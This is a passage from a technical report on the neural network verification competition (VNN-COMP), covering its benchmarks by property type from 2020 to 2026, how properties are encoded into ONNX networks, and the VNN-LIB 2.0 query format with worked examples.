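A and b are the coefficients of one linear formula, and L and U are the margins allowed for its error. Both limits depend on x. The proposers write that they added a skip connection because of VNN-LIB's limitations. A further linear layer combines the inputs with the controller's output. Each linear formula has its own coefficients, which may be why the benchmark has ten network files.

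A proof guarantees a bound on the approximation error, so anyone analysing the taxiing aircraft over time can use the linear formula with its margin instead of a network with 203,000 parameters. The quadrotor benchmark had no such bound for its simplified dynamics.

Ladner and colleagues list nine tools that settled all 60 instances, including the unsound SobolBox. The added layers are linear, so a verifier has nothing new to approximate, and with only four inputs it can also split the input ranges. Splitting mattered. SuperSimple, which does not split, proved only 14 of the 59 true properties.

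### Power-flow equations as layers

The ml4acopf benchmark comes from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory. AC optimal power flow is the problem of deciding how much each power plant should produce to meet demand cheaply without overloading any line. Solving it exactly is slow, so researchers train networks to predict the solution from the demand at each point of the grid. These predictions can violate the physics of the grid, and the benchmark tests how large the violations can be.

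The physics involves products and trigonometric functions. For a line without losses, the textbook formula for the power it carries is

```
P = V1 * V2 * sin(d) / X
```

where V1 and V2 are the voltages at the two ends, d is the difference between their phase angles and X is a constant of the line. VNN-LIB has no sine, so the proposers put the equations into the network. Its front part predicts the solution with matrix multiplications and ReLUs. Its back part computes how far the prediction violates each constraint, using sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids (smooth S-shaped functions).

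The file then compares the violation with a tolerance, for four kinds of constraint:

- the power entering and leaving each node of the grid balances
- no line carries more power than its limits allow
- every generator stays within its limits
- every voltage stays within its limits

The first of these needs a tolerance in any case, since a predicted solution will almost never balance exactly.

The added operations make the proof harder in a way that ReLUs do not. Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes it exactly linear on each side, but a sine is still curved on any range. If a verifier encloses the sine between straight lines, halving the range cuts the error to about a quarter but never to zero. The verifier has to keep splitting until the error is smaller than the margin by which the property holds.

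α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 instances, Vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40. No other tool settled more than 19, and ACT, Bright, CORA and nnenum did not enter. Bright, for one, supports only ReLU activations. The equations are not the only difficulty, because these networks have between 22 and 402 inputs, while LinearizeNN has four.

The 62 proofs do not show that the predictions are good enough for a grid, because the tolerances depend partly on what the networks could pass. The proposers adjusted both the tolerance and the size of the demand changes by testing whether projected gradient descent could easily find a counterexample. Accordingly, SuperSimple's gradient search found none, while α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT found six each. The proposers also note that their demand changes do not exactly follow physical laws.

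### Images drawn by a second network

Putting an image generator in front of the classifier avoids the impossible pictures in MetaRoom's boxes. For the earlier example of an edge moving across two pixels, two formulas with a single input t between 0 and 1 produce exactly the real pictures:

```
p = 0.2 + 0.6*t
q = 0.8 - 0.6*t
```

The input region is now an interval for t, and no value of t gives the impossible picture with both pixels at 0.8. The verifier must still track the relation between p and q. Separate ranges for p and q turn the line back into the full square, while linear bounds in t preserve the line.

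The distribution-shift benchmark, from the team behind the verifier Marabou, builds its property into the network using a trained generator and a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The generator takes an image and a few latent numbers that describe a shear, which slants the digit, and outputs the slanted image. The network has 792 inputs, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the other eight inputs should be the latent numbers. A query fixes the image and lets the latent numbers vary around the average shear that another network computes for that image. The property is that the classifier labels every resulting image correctly.

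Six tools solved all 72 instances, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. ACT also reported the 64 proofs but found only one of the counterexamples. The organisers penalised it on the other seven instances, and it received ten penalties in total in the regular track.

The cGAN benchmark joins the generator and discriminator of a conditional generative adversarial network trained by Feiyang Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak. In such a network, the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones. Here the generator takes a distance and four noise values and produces a camera image of a vehicle that far ahead. The discriminator classifies the image as real or fake and estimates the distance. When the inputs vary within small ranges, the estimate must stay within a slightly wider range around the requested distance.

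α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 instances, with eight proofs and 12 counterexamples. PyRAT settled 19 and NeuralSAT 16. SobolBox was credited with nine unsat answers, one more than α,β-CROWN, but was penalised on two instances and ended with a score of zero. With only five inputs, its dense sampling still wasn't reliable. One of its nine credited answers is on an instance that α,β-CROWN left undecided, and it earned the points because no tool produced a counterexample.

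A proof about a composed network covers only the images that the generator can produce from the permitted inputs. For MetaRoom, a proof carries over to the real pictures because the box contains them, but nothing guarantees that a trained generator can produce every real image. A slanted handwritten digit may differ from everything the generator can produce, and the proof then does not apply to it. The benchmark descriptions give no measure of how closely the generated images match real ones. The 59 LinearizeNN proofs therefore hold for the controller on generated taxiway images, but not necessarily on the images that the aircraft's camera records.

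The generator can also produce images that would never occur, so a counterexample may be unrealistic. Another problem in the cGAN benchmark is that the property compares the requested distance with the discriminator's estimate, not with the distance visible in the image. If the requested distance is 10 metres, the generator draws a car 12 metres away, and the discriminator estimates 10, the property holds although both networks are wrong.

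### Two runs in one network

Some properties compare two runs of the same network. For example, a database may use a network to estimate how many records a query will return. A search for customers aged 20 to 40 cannot return fewer records than one for ages 20 to 30, so the estimate should not fall when the range widens. *Characterizing Neural Network Verification for Systems with NN4SYSBENCH*, which describes the NN4Sys networks, presents this monotonicity requirement as a property that ordinary input and output constraints do not cover.

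NN4Sys has included properties that involve two network runs since at least 2022. Müller and colleagues and the 2026 report both describe the requirement in words, but neither explains how the files encode it. Because VNN-LIB 1.0 allows only one network with one input and one output, the two runs must have been part of a single ONNX file, which matches the general practice of merging models that Roy and colleagues describe.

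On the small network, a merged file for the claim "raising x0 never lowers y0" could compute

```
a = ReLU(x0 - x1)           ; first run
b = ReLU((x0 + d) - x1)     ; second run, with x0 raised by d
h = a - b                   ; positive if the score fell
```

with x0 and x1 between 0 and 1 and d between 0 and 0.5. The third input, d, solves a second problem with the format. If the two runs had separate inputs, the file would have to require that one is larger than the other, and a box cannot express that. With d as an input, "larger" simply means that d is at least 0.

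The violation in the file would be `(>= Y_0 0.001)`, where Y_0 is h. A threshold of 0 would be wrong because the claim allows the score to stay the same. For example, at x0 = 0.2, x1 = 0.9 and d = 0.1, y0 is zero in both runs, so h is 0 although the claim holds.

The true maximum of h is 0, but interval bounds give an upper limit of 1 and linear bounds give 0.5. Splitting on the ReLU in the first run is enough to prove that h is at most 0. If that ReLU outputs zero, h is −b, which is at most 0. Otherwise a is x0 − x1 and b is larger than a by d, so h is −d, which is also at most 0.

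Merging adds more work for larger networks. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLU neurons, which raises the number of on-off combinations from 2^300 to 2^600. Many of these combinations are impossible because the copies share their weights and receive related inputs, but a verifier that reads the merged file treats the 600 neurons as separate. It has to compute bounds for the second copy from scratch, even where the first copy's bounds would also be valid. According to Roy and colleagues, declaring two networks identical, as version 2.0 allows, makes verification much more efficient because the solver can transfer bounds between them.

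A monotonicity claim about one fixed input doesn't need a second copy of the network. A proposer can compute the output at that input in advance, such as y0 = 0.4 at (0.6, 0.2), and ask whether y0 falls below 0.4 anywhere between x0 = 0.6 and x0 = 0.8. Collins Aerospace's monotonicity properties for its remaining-useful-life networks are defined around a given point, so they fit this simpler encoding. The claim is weaker than full monotonicity, because a network whose output rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and then drops to 0.5 would pass.

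### The verified file and the deployed file

Roy and colleagues point out that after merging, the verified file is no longer the one that runs. A grid operator would run only the predictor at the front of an ml4acopf network. To apply the proof to it, the operator has to trust that the script that assembled the larger network copied the predictor correctly.

Part of the specification also moves into the ONNX file, where few people will look for it. The VNN-LIB file for ml4acopf compares a number with a tolerance, and only the ONNX file defines what the number means. If the script had the wrong sign in front of a sine, a verifier could correctly prove a statement about the wrong equations, and a reader of the VNN-LIB file could not detect the error.

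Anyone with both files can check that the predictor was copied correctly by extracting it from the larger network and comparing its weights with those of the deployed predictor. The same check works for the controller in LinearizeNN and the classifier in the distribution-shift benchmark.

It does not work for the learned indexes in NN4Sys, because the larger network that replaced the original tree of networks has its own weights. A composed file could in principle have kept the tree by running every lower-level network and selecting one result. But the selection depends on the upper network's prediction, and a tiny change in the input can switch it from one lower network to another. If a box of inputs contains such a switch, the verifier has to consider several lower networks at once.

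## The benchmarks of 2020 to 2026 counted by kind of property

A query on a merged network doesn't show what kind of property it checks. The distribution-shift and ml4acopf queries both consist of a box of inputs and a few inequalities on the outputs, although one is about slanted digits and the other about power lines. A count by kind therefore has to rely on the proposers' descriptions of their benchmarks.

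The count uses five classes: local robustness, designers' rules and output bounds, controllers over time, relational properties, and synthetic tests, which are benchmarks built to test the verifiers themselves. The doubtful cases are settled as follows:

- The subject of the claim decides the class, whatever the encoding. Distribution shift counts as local robustness because a slightly changed digit must keep its label. LinearizeNN, ml4acopf and cGAN count as output bounds.
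- NN4Sys and Collins RUL mix several kinds of property. No report gives the number of instances of each kind, so both count entirely as rules.
- ReluSplitter takes networks from older benchmarks and rewrites them so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. It counts as a synthetic test, although most of its source benchmarks concern image classifiers. TLLVerifyBench has random thresholds and could also go there, but its properties have the form of output bounds.
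- Where a description is missing, the stated application or the name decides. MalBeWare is a malware classifier and counts as local robustness, and the monotonic and isomorphic variants of ACAS Xu count as relational. CCTSDB, Collins Aerospace and Smart Turn stay unclassified.

### The count for each edition

The table gives the number of benchmarks in each class, with the number of instances in brackets for the last three editions. It combines the regular and extended tracks.

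| Edition | Local robustness | Rule or output bound | Controller | Relational | Synthetic test | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers | ACAS Xu | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022, scored only | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 10 (2,167) | 7 (647) | 1 (40) | 0 | 0 | 2 (45) |
| 2025 | 11 (2,317) | 7 (624) | 2 (92) | 0 | 3 (370) | 2 (45) |
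| 2026 | 12 (2,377) | 7 (624) | 3 (142) | 2 (100) | 3 (280) | 3 (95) |

The 2020 counts come from the summary of the first three years by Brix, Müller and colleagues, the 2021 counts from the report by Bak and colleagues, and the 2022 counts from the report by Müller and colleagues. The 2023 row counts the 13 benchmarks whose names in the 2024 results still include "2023", so 13 is a minimum.

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) does not list the number of instances, and neither does the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues. Both reports give the number and percentage of instances each tool solved, from which the total can be calculated. In 2025, for example, α,β-CROWN solved 171 ReluSplitter instances, or 77.7 percent, so there were 220.

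### The rosters

In 2021, the rules came from ACAS Xu and NN4Sys. The other seven benchmarks used classifiers for MNIST or CIFAR-10: CIFAR10-ResNet, CIFAR2020, ERAN, Marabou-CIFAR10, MNIST-FC, Oval21 and VeriVITAL.

The 2022 edition scored 12 benchmarks, if its two SRI ResNet sets count as one. The seven local robustness benchmarks were the SRI ResNets, MNIST-FC, Oval21, VGGNet16, Carvana UNet, the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, and CIFAR Biasfield, which varies the brightness smoothly across an image. NN4Sys, TLLVerifyBench and Collins RUL contained rules. The two controller benchmarks were the reinforcement learning networks and a set of networks that predict how the possible states of a dynamical system spread over time.

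Among the 2023 benchmarks, ACAS Xu, cGAN, Collins RUL, ml4acopf, NN4Sys and TLLVerifyBench count as rules, while distribution shift, MetaRoom, traffic signs, VGGNet16, ViT and YOLO count as local robustness. CCTSDB is the one unclassified benchmark.

The next table lists the instances of every benchmark since 2024, and "ext." marks the extended track. The last column gives the number of inputs that can vary, where the reports state it.

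| Benchmark | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Local robustness** | | | | |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 200 | 200 | 9,408 |
| ViT | 200 ext. | 200 ext. | 200 | 3,072 |
| CORA | 180 | 180 | 180 | 784 or 3,072 |
| MalBeWare | – | 150 | 150 | about 4,000 |
| MetaRoom | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5,376 |
| Distribution shift | 72 | 72 | 72 | 792 |
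| YOLO | 72 ext. | 72 ext. | 72 | 8,112 |
| Challenging certified training | – | – | 60 | 3,072 or more |
| Traffic signs | 45 ext. | 45 ext. | 45 | 2,700 to 12,288 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 ext. | 18 ext. | 18 | up to 150,528 |
| **Rule or output bound** | | | | |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 194 | 194 | 1 to 308 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 5 |
| ml4acopf | 92 ext. | 69 ext. | 69 | 22 to 402 |
| Collins RUL | 62 | 62 | 62 | 400 to 800 |
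| LinearizeNN | 60 | 60 | 60 | 4 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 32 | 32 | 32 | 2 |
| cGAN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 5 |
| **Controller** | | | | |
| LSNC, later LSNC-ReLU | 40 ext. | 80 ext. | 80 | 8, later 6 |
| cersyve | – | 12 | 12 | 2 to 6 |
| Adaptive cruise control | – | – | 50 ext. | not stated |
| **Relational** | | | | |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | – | – | 50 ext. | not stated |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | – | – | 50 ext. | not stated |
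| **Synthetic test** | | | | |
| ReluSplitter | – | 220 ext. | 120 | 5 to about 3,000 |
| SAT ReLU | – | 100 | 100 | 2 to 100 |
| SoundnessBench | – | 50 | 60 | about 12,000 |
| **Unclassified** | | | | |
| CCTSDB | 39 ext. | 39 ext. | 39 ext. | 2 |
| Smart Turn | – | – | 50 ext. | not stated |
| Collins Aerospace | 6 ext. | 6 ext. | 6 ext. | 1.2 million |

The benchmark overviews in all three years' reports list YOLO as having 1 to 308 inputs. This is probably a copying error, because 1 to 308 is the range for NN4Sys, and YOLO's 52 by 52 pixel colour images have 8,112 values each.

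### What stayed, what arrived and what left

The benchmarks have covered local robustness and designers' rules since 2020. ACAS Xu dates from that year and is missing only from the scored benchmarks of 2022. Controllers first appeared in 2022, were absent in 2023 and returned in 2024 with LSNC, the predecessor of LSNC-ReLU. Synthetic tests were added in 2025. The first benchmarks devoted to relational properties were added in 2026, although NN4Sys had included some of these properties for years.

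No class of property has disappeared for good, but some tasks have. Carvana UNet was the only benchmark in which a network had to label individual pixels, and no other benchmark has replaced it. Three older benchmarks, MNIST-FC, Oval21 and CIFAR Biasfield, are now used only as source material for ReluSplitter.

Since 2024 the roster has grown from 20 benchmarks to 25 and then 30. Every 2024 benchmark remains, though ml4acopf lost an older version with 23 instances and LSNC changed substantially. The 2024 version of LSNC had two networks, both containing the quadrotor's equations with their sines and cosines. In 2025 the proposers switched to the small ReLU network that approximates the equations, so tools that support only ReLU networks could also attempt the benchmark.

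A benchmark's instances can change from year to year because scripts often draw new ones. Collins RUL had 62 instances in all three editions, but the number with counterexamples fell from 32 to 23 to 17.

The ten benchmarks added since 2024 are much more varied than the older ones. Only two of them, MalBeWare and challenging certified training, concern local robustness. Three are synthetic tests, two involve controllers, two are relational and one is unclassified. Local robustness benchmarks made up seven of nine in 2021, half in 2024 and 12 of 30 in 2026.

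The mix of instances has changed less than the mix of benchmarks. Local robustness accounted for 75 percent of all instances in 2024, 67 percent in 2025 and 66 percent in 2026. The ten new benchmarks are mostly small. Together they had 702 instances in 2026, fewer than the 1,080 in safeNLP alone.

### Two counts of the 2026 regular track

Ladner and colleagues give two lists that place some benchmarks in different tracks. Their statistics list 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in the regular track. Their overview of network types places seven of these in the extended track (ml4acopf, ViT, LSNC-ReLU, VGGNet16, traffic signs, YOLO and ReluSplitter) and omits the five benchmarks that were new in 2026. The overview's track labels are the same as in the 2025 overview, so the organisers probably forgot to update them. The winner's regular-track results cover 24 benchmarks, matching the statistics.

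| Class | Instances | Share | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 2,377 | 70.5% | 12 | 50.0% |
| Rule or output bound | 624 | 18.5% | 7 | 29.2% |
| Synthetic test | 280 | 8.3% | 3 | 12.5% |
| Controller | 92 | 2.7% | 2 | 8.3% |
| Relational | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Local robustness makes up about 70 percent of the instances but only half of the benchmarks. Both figures depend on how the doubtful cases are counted. Leaving out MalBeWare, which has no description, and distribution shift, whose images come from a generator, gives 2,155 instances (64 percent) in 10 benchmarks. Keeping those two and adding ReluSplitter, Collins RUL and cGAN would give 2,580 instances (76 percent) in 15 benchmarks, which is too many because ReluSplitter also draws on ACAS Xu and Collins RUL also contains if-then rules.

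Most of the difference between the two counts comes from safeNLP, which supplies 32 percent of the regular track's instances and 45 percent of its local robustness instances. Without safeNLP, local robustness accounts for 1,297 of the remaining 2,293 instances, or 57 percent. The relational benchmarks are all in the extended track.

The regular track grew by 674 instances between 2025 and 2026, but 604 of them belong to the seven benchmarks that moved from the extended track. Another 60 come from challenging certified training and ten from a larger SoundnessBench. Across both tracks, the competition grew by only 170 instances, partly because ReluSplitter shrank by 100.

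### Size and type of the networks

The largest inputs grew quickly at first. The early image classifiers took 784 inputs for an MNIST digit or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. VGGNet16 raised the maximum to 150,528 in 2022, and by 2024 the Collins Aerospace network had 1.2 million. No benchmark with a stated size has exceeded that since. VGGNet16 is still the largest network by number of weights, with 138 million.

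A typical instance is small. In the 2026 regular track, at least 1,471 of the 3,373 instances, or 44 percent, have 30 inputs or fewer, and about 3 percent have more than 10,000 inputs. The networks of safeNLP, ACAS Xu, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, which together account for 40 percent of the instances, have at most about 13,000 weights each.

The number of network files is also a misleading measure of variety. The regular track has 467 files, but 304 of them belong to MetaRoom, SAT ReLU and ReluSplitter, which have little more than one instance per file.

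The types of network have changed more than their size. Ordinary ReLU classifiers dominated the first editions. By 2023 the competition also had transformers, an object detector, binarised networks and power-flow networks containing sines and cosines. Most benchmarks added since then use simple architectures again. MalBeWare, cersyve, SAT ReLU, ReluSplitter and SoundnessBench all use ReLU networks, so the newer benchmarks add variety mainly in the properties to be proved.

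### Claims that no edition contains

Several kinds of claim are missing from every benchmark with a published description. Smart Turn has none, so it could be an exception.

No benchmark requires a verifier to determine whether a network misclassifies fewer than one in a thousand inputs drawn from a stated distribution, though for many products that would be the more natural requirement.

No benchmark contains a global robustness property, which would require any two sufficiently similar inputs, anywhere in the input space, to get similar scores.

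**Fairness.** A bank might want proof that its network gives the same answer to two loan applicants who differ only in sex. The NNV team lists fairness among the properties its newest version handles, but no benchmark tests it.

All the benchmarks fix the network's weights and vary its inputs. A designer might also want to know whether a decision survives small errors in the stored weights, for example after a hardware fault. NNV's description mentions this kind of analysis.

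No benchmark includes a property about text that a language model generates. The only language benchmark with a description, safeNLP, uses classifiers with about 4,000 weights and two output classes.

An aircraft designer may want to know whether, for every approach of another aircraft, at least one piece of advice avoids a collision. This claim has an "at least one" inside an "every", but the competition's queries only test whether a violating input exists.

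**Behaviour over many steps.** None of the controller benchmarks with descriptions contains a deadline like those in ARCH-COMP.

The overviews for 2024 to 2026 also list no graph neural networks and no recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a memory forward. According to their developers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV all support recurrent networks, and NNV also supports graph neural networks.

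## VNN-LIB 2.0 and the limits of the format

Global robustness and fairness both compare two runs of one network. Version 1.0 could express them only if the two copies were first merged into a single network. Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and relate them directly. Some claims the benchmarks leave out still cannot be written as a query, such as a guarantee that a network fails on at most one input in a thousand, or a claim about all future steps of a controller.

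### Four faults of version 1.0

Roy and colleagues, who developed version 2.0, name four faults in its predecessor.

Before version 2.0, VNN-LIB had no formal syntax. Demarchi and colleagues adopted the SMT-LIB language without writing a grammar for the subset that verifiers should accept, so each team chose its own subset, and the teams' parsers were incompatible.

It was not expressive enough, because it assumed one network with one input and one output.

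Every variable in a VNN-LIB 1.0 file is a "Real", while the network usually computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers. The file doesn't specify whether the verifier has to account for the rounding.

It also had no semantics, meaning no definition of the exact mathematical problem that a given file represents. Without one, nobody can prove that a verifier solves the right problem, or that a program for simplifying queries preserves their meaning.

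### Did version 1.0 allow sums?

The sources disagree on one point of expressiveness. Suppose a designer wants two outputs never to add up to more than 1.5. The violation would be

```
(assert (> (+ Y_0 Y_1) 1.5))
```

Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, so this line was already legal there. Ladner and colleagues, however, list linear arithmetic constraints among the things version 1.0 could not express.

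The original description supports the first view. Demarchi and colleagues express properties in SMT-LIB, which includes both linear and nonlinear arithmetic, and they exclude neither when explaining how to write a property.

Some tools supported less than the language could express. NNV represents a property with a box and half-spaces, which can express a constraint on a sum of outputs but not on a sum of two inputs. The LinearizeNN proposers did not rely on the format for their linear formula. SobolBox, by contrast, passes version 1.0 files to the SMT solver Z3, which handles sums.

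So linear arithmetic was probably legal in version 1.0, but a benchmark proposer could not count on tools to read it. Roy and colleagues seem to describe what the language allowed, and Ladner and colleagues what tools supported in practice. The 2.0 paper is not quite consistent on this, since another passage lists nonlinear arithmetic among the new features that verifiers need not support at once.

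### The first query rewritten

A version 2.0 file has a line with the format's version, then the network declarations, then the assertions. Without the version line, the robustness query for the small network at radius 0.1 becomes:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

; input region
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.5) (<= X[0] 0.7)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.1) (<= X[1] 0.3)))

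; violation: class 1 scores at least as high as class 0
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

The name f is a label that the user links to an ONNX file when starting the verifier. X and Y need not match any names in that file, so the query still works if a team exports its model again and the software renames everything.

The number in square brackets after the type is the shape, so this variable is a list of two numbers. For an image the shape has several dimensions, and X[0,2] is the element in row 0 and column 2. The query must give one index per dimension, so it no longer matters whether a reader unrolls an image by rows or by columns.

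The type `real` lets the verifier treat the network as an exact function on the real numbers. Roy and colleagues added it because many existing verifiers reason that way and would otherwise not have complied with the standard. A query that uses `real` must use it everywhere. A query can instead use any number type that ONNX offers, such as float32 or int32, and it then concerns the network as it runs with those numbers, including rounding.

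Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and the format does not convert a float16 value to float32 even where that would be harmless. Constants take their type from the variables around them, so a checker rejects `(<= 0.0 1.0)`, which has no variable.

Assertions can use addition, subtraction, multiplication and the six usual comparisons, and can join conditions with "and" and "or". The grammar has no "not" or "if-then", so an author who wants the opposite of "a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1" has to write "a > 1 or b > 1". For ordinary numbers, this doesn't limit what authors can express, because the opposite of every comparison is also available, but people make mistakes when they negate conditions by hand.

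### Several inputs and hidden values

A network declaration can list any number of inputs and outputs. One example network in the paper takes a photograph and ten metadata values, and returns the corners of a bounding box and 1,000 class scores. The verifier matches the declared inputs and outputs to those in the ONNX file by order. A wrong order causes a type error if the shapes differ. Swapping two inputs of the same type and shape causes no error, and the query then constrains the wrong input.

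Queries can also refer to values inside the network. In the small network, y1 contains a ReLU applied to x0 + x1 − 1. If the ONNX file calls this intermediate result "sum", the declaration

```
(declare-hidden S real [1] "sum")
```

goes between the input and the output, and `(assert (> S[0] 0.0))` then limits the search to inputs for which that ReLU is active. Roy and colleagues have larger cases in mind, such as the encoding that one half of a network passes to the other. Hidden values give up some of the independence from the ONNX file, because a new export that renames "sum" breaks the query.

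### A standard with blanks for ONNX to fill

A VNN-LIB query depends on a network stored in ONNX, a format that keeps changing. If the VNN-LIB standard described ONNX in detail, every ONNX release would require a new version of the standard.

Roy and colleagues solve this with what they call a network theory, a list of blanks that a model format has to fill in. The blanks include:

- the number types that exist and the values that belong to each
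- the results that count as a model's outputs, and how to refer to an intermediate one
- when two models have the same structure
- the function that a model computes
- what adding or comparing two of its numbers means

The rest of the standard refers only to these placeholders. Each opset, a numbered version of ONNX's operations, fills them in its own way. If ONNX adds a new floating-point type, what fills the placeholders changes, but VNN-LIB stays the same. The type `real` works the same way, replacing all number types with a single one and the model's function with its real-valued version.

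The query does not specify the opset, so the verifier takes it from the ONNX file and should report an error if two networks in one query use different opsets. The same query can therefore mean slightly different things with different ONNX files, so Roy and colleagues stress that users should record the ONNX version along with the VNN-LIB version.

They also wrote the entire standard in Agda, a program that checks mathematical definitions and proofs, which rules out contradictions between its parts. But ONNX has no formal semantics, and a query's meaning is exact only when the network's computation is exactly defined. A working group formed in 2024 to write a semantics for part of ONNX had not announced a release date by 2026. The competition checks counterexamples by taking the output of one fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime as the network's output.

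### Two copies of one network

The claim "raising x0 never lowers y0" needed a merged file under version 1.0, with an extra input for the size of the increase. In version 2.0 the query declares the small network twice:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [2]))

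; both runs: inputs between 0 and 1
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)
             (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= U[0] 0.0) (<= U[0] 1.0)
             (>= U[1] 0.0) (<= U[1] 1.0)))

; second run: x0 at least as large, x1 the same
(assert (>= U[0] X[0]))
(assert (== U[1] X[1]))

; violation: the score for class 0 is lower in the second run
(assert (< V[0] Y[0]))
```

The answer is unsat, because y0 = ReLU(x0 − x1) cannot fall when x0 rises. The ONNX file is the one a company would deploy, and the strict comparison in the last line removes the need for the merged version's small tolerance.

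A counterexample now consists of one input for each declared network. If the claim were "raising x1 never lowers y0", the inputs (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.3) would refute it, because y0 falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

The line `(equal-to f)` means that the verifier receives the same model file for both names. Two different files that compute the same function do not qualify. Because the file is the same, if Y[0] stays between 0 and 1 on this region, V[0] does too. The paper's example calls the second network "f-copy", but the paper's grammar does not allow hyphens in names.

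Shared bounds alone do not prove the claim, because two separate ranges from 0 to 1 still allow Y[0] = 1 and V[0] = 0. The verifier must also track how the two inputs are related. PyRAT's developers say their tool can do this because it uses zonotopes. A zonotope describes a set by a centre and error terms, and if the same error term appears in both runs, much of it cancels when the verifier subtracts one output from the other.

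The declaration `isomorphic-to` covers two networks with the same structure and different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. Suppose a retrained version of the small network computes ReLU(0.98·x0 − x1) where the original has ReLU(x0 − x1). To ask whether the scores ever differ by more than 0.05 on the same input, the query needs these assertions in addition to the input bounds:

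```
(assert (== U[0] X[0]))
(assert (== U[1] X[1]))
(assert (or (> (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.05)
            (> (- V[0] Y[0]) 0.05)))
```

This is also unsat, because the arguments of the two ReLUs differ by at most 0.02 when x0 is between 0 and 1, and applying a ReLU to two numbers never increases the difference between them.

Roy and colleagues also mention quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, but the strict types restrict this use. Although two isomorphic networks may have different number types, no assertion can compare a float32 output with an int8 output. A proposer can avoid this problem by building the quantised network with float32 inputs and outputs. Declaring everything `real` also works, but then the verifier may ignore rounding, which could be the effect the user wanted to check.

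Global robustness also becomes easy to write. Two copies of the network receive inputs that differ by at most 0.01 in each position, and a violation occurs when their scores differ by more than some limit. For y0 in the small network, any limit of 0.02 or more gives unsat, and the proof covers the whole input space instead of a box around one point.

### Four benchmarks without a version 1.0 file

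Four of the 2026 benchmarks exist only in version 2.0. Each has 50 instances with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues describe none of them, so readers have to infer what they contain from the benchmark names.

Monotonic ACAS Xu presumably tests whether a score of an aircraft network moves in one direction as an input grows, which requires two copies of the network. Isomorphic ACAS Xu probably compares the outputs of two networks that share the ACAS Xu structure. The multimodal benchmark, Smart Turn, must involve a network with more than one kind of input. The adaptive cruise control benchmark has "non-linear" in its name, so its constraints probably multiply variables.

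A braking rule would be a natural example. The car in the safety-certificate example needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. If X[0] is its speed, X[2] the distance to an obstacle and Y[0] the acceleration that the controller chooses, a violation of "brake by at least 3 when the distance is at most the stopping distance" is

```
(assert (<= (* 10.0 X[2]) (* X[0] X[0])))
(assert (> Y[0] -3.0))
```

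Under version 1.0, a proposer would have added a layer that squares the speed.

The table gives proofs and counterexamples for every tool with an accepted answer on at least one of the four.

| Tool | Cruise control | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Monotonic ACAS Xu | Smart Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 / 16 | 46 / 4 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 |
| Vibecheck | 32 / 17 | 34 / 4 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 |
| PyRAT | 32 / 17 | 40 / 0 | 0 / 50 | none |
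| CORA | none | 28 / 4 | 0 / 47 | none |
| NNV | 18 / 1 | none | 0 / 50 | none |
| n2v | 23 / 16 | none | none | none |

The isomorphic benchmark is the best evidence that verifiers can prove relational claims. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, proving 46 of them, and CORA proved 28.

The monotonic benchmark gives no such evidence, because every instance has a counterexample. A tool could get full marks by searching over pairs of inputs, and NNV, which found only one counterexample on cruise control, found all 50 here. The networks' training does not guarantee that any score is monotonic. Without a description, outsiders cannot tell whether the 50 refuted claims were rules the aircraft system should obey. Smart Turn is just as one-sided, although only two tools could handle it.

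In the cruise control results, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties, which leaves at most 16 that are false, yet Vibecheck and PyRAT each received points for 17 counterexamples. So the organisers credited both a proof and a counterexample for at least one instance. The 2026 rules allow this when the network's output misses the violation by less than 0.0001. The counterexample then earns points, and the opposing proof loses none.

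### How far the tools have moved

Ladner and colleagues call the new format widely adopted. They report that the tools handled most of the 2.0 files and fell back to the version 1.0 file when they encountered something unknown.

That is true of the syntax, but fewer tools use the new features. Six of the 13 tools settled at least one instance from the four new benchmarks, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck scored on all four. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in the regular track, entered only that track. SobolBox reads only version 1.0, and Agate's reader for the new version could not yet handle strict inequalities, which the monotonicity query above uses. The four new benchmarks contain 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances, or 5.5 percent.

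The developers of VNN-LIB 2.0 planned for teams to adopt it gradually. Through the standard's command-line interface, a verifier can report, for example, that it accepts only single-network queries, so a team can adopt the new syntax first and the harder features later. The standard also defines named subsets of the language, as SMT-LIB does. The developers supply readers for C++, Python and Julia, which Daggitt says ran between 2 and 1,000 times faster than the readers in some existing verifiers. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

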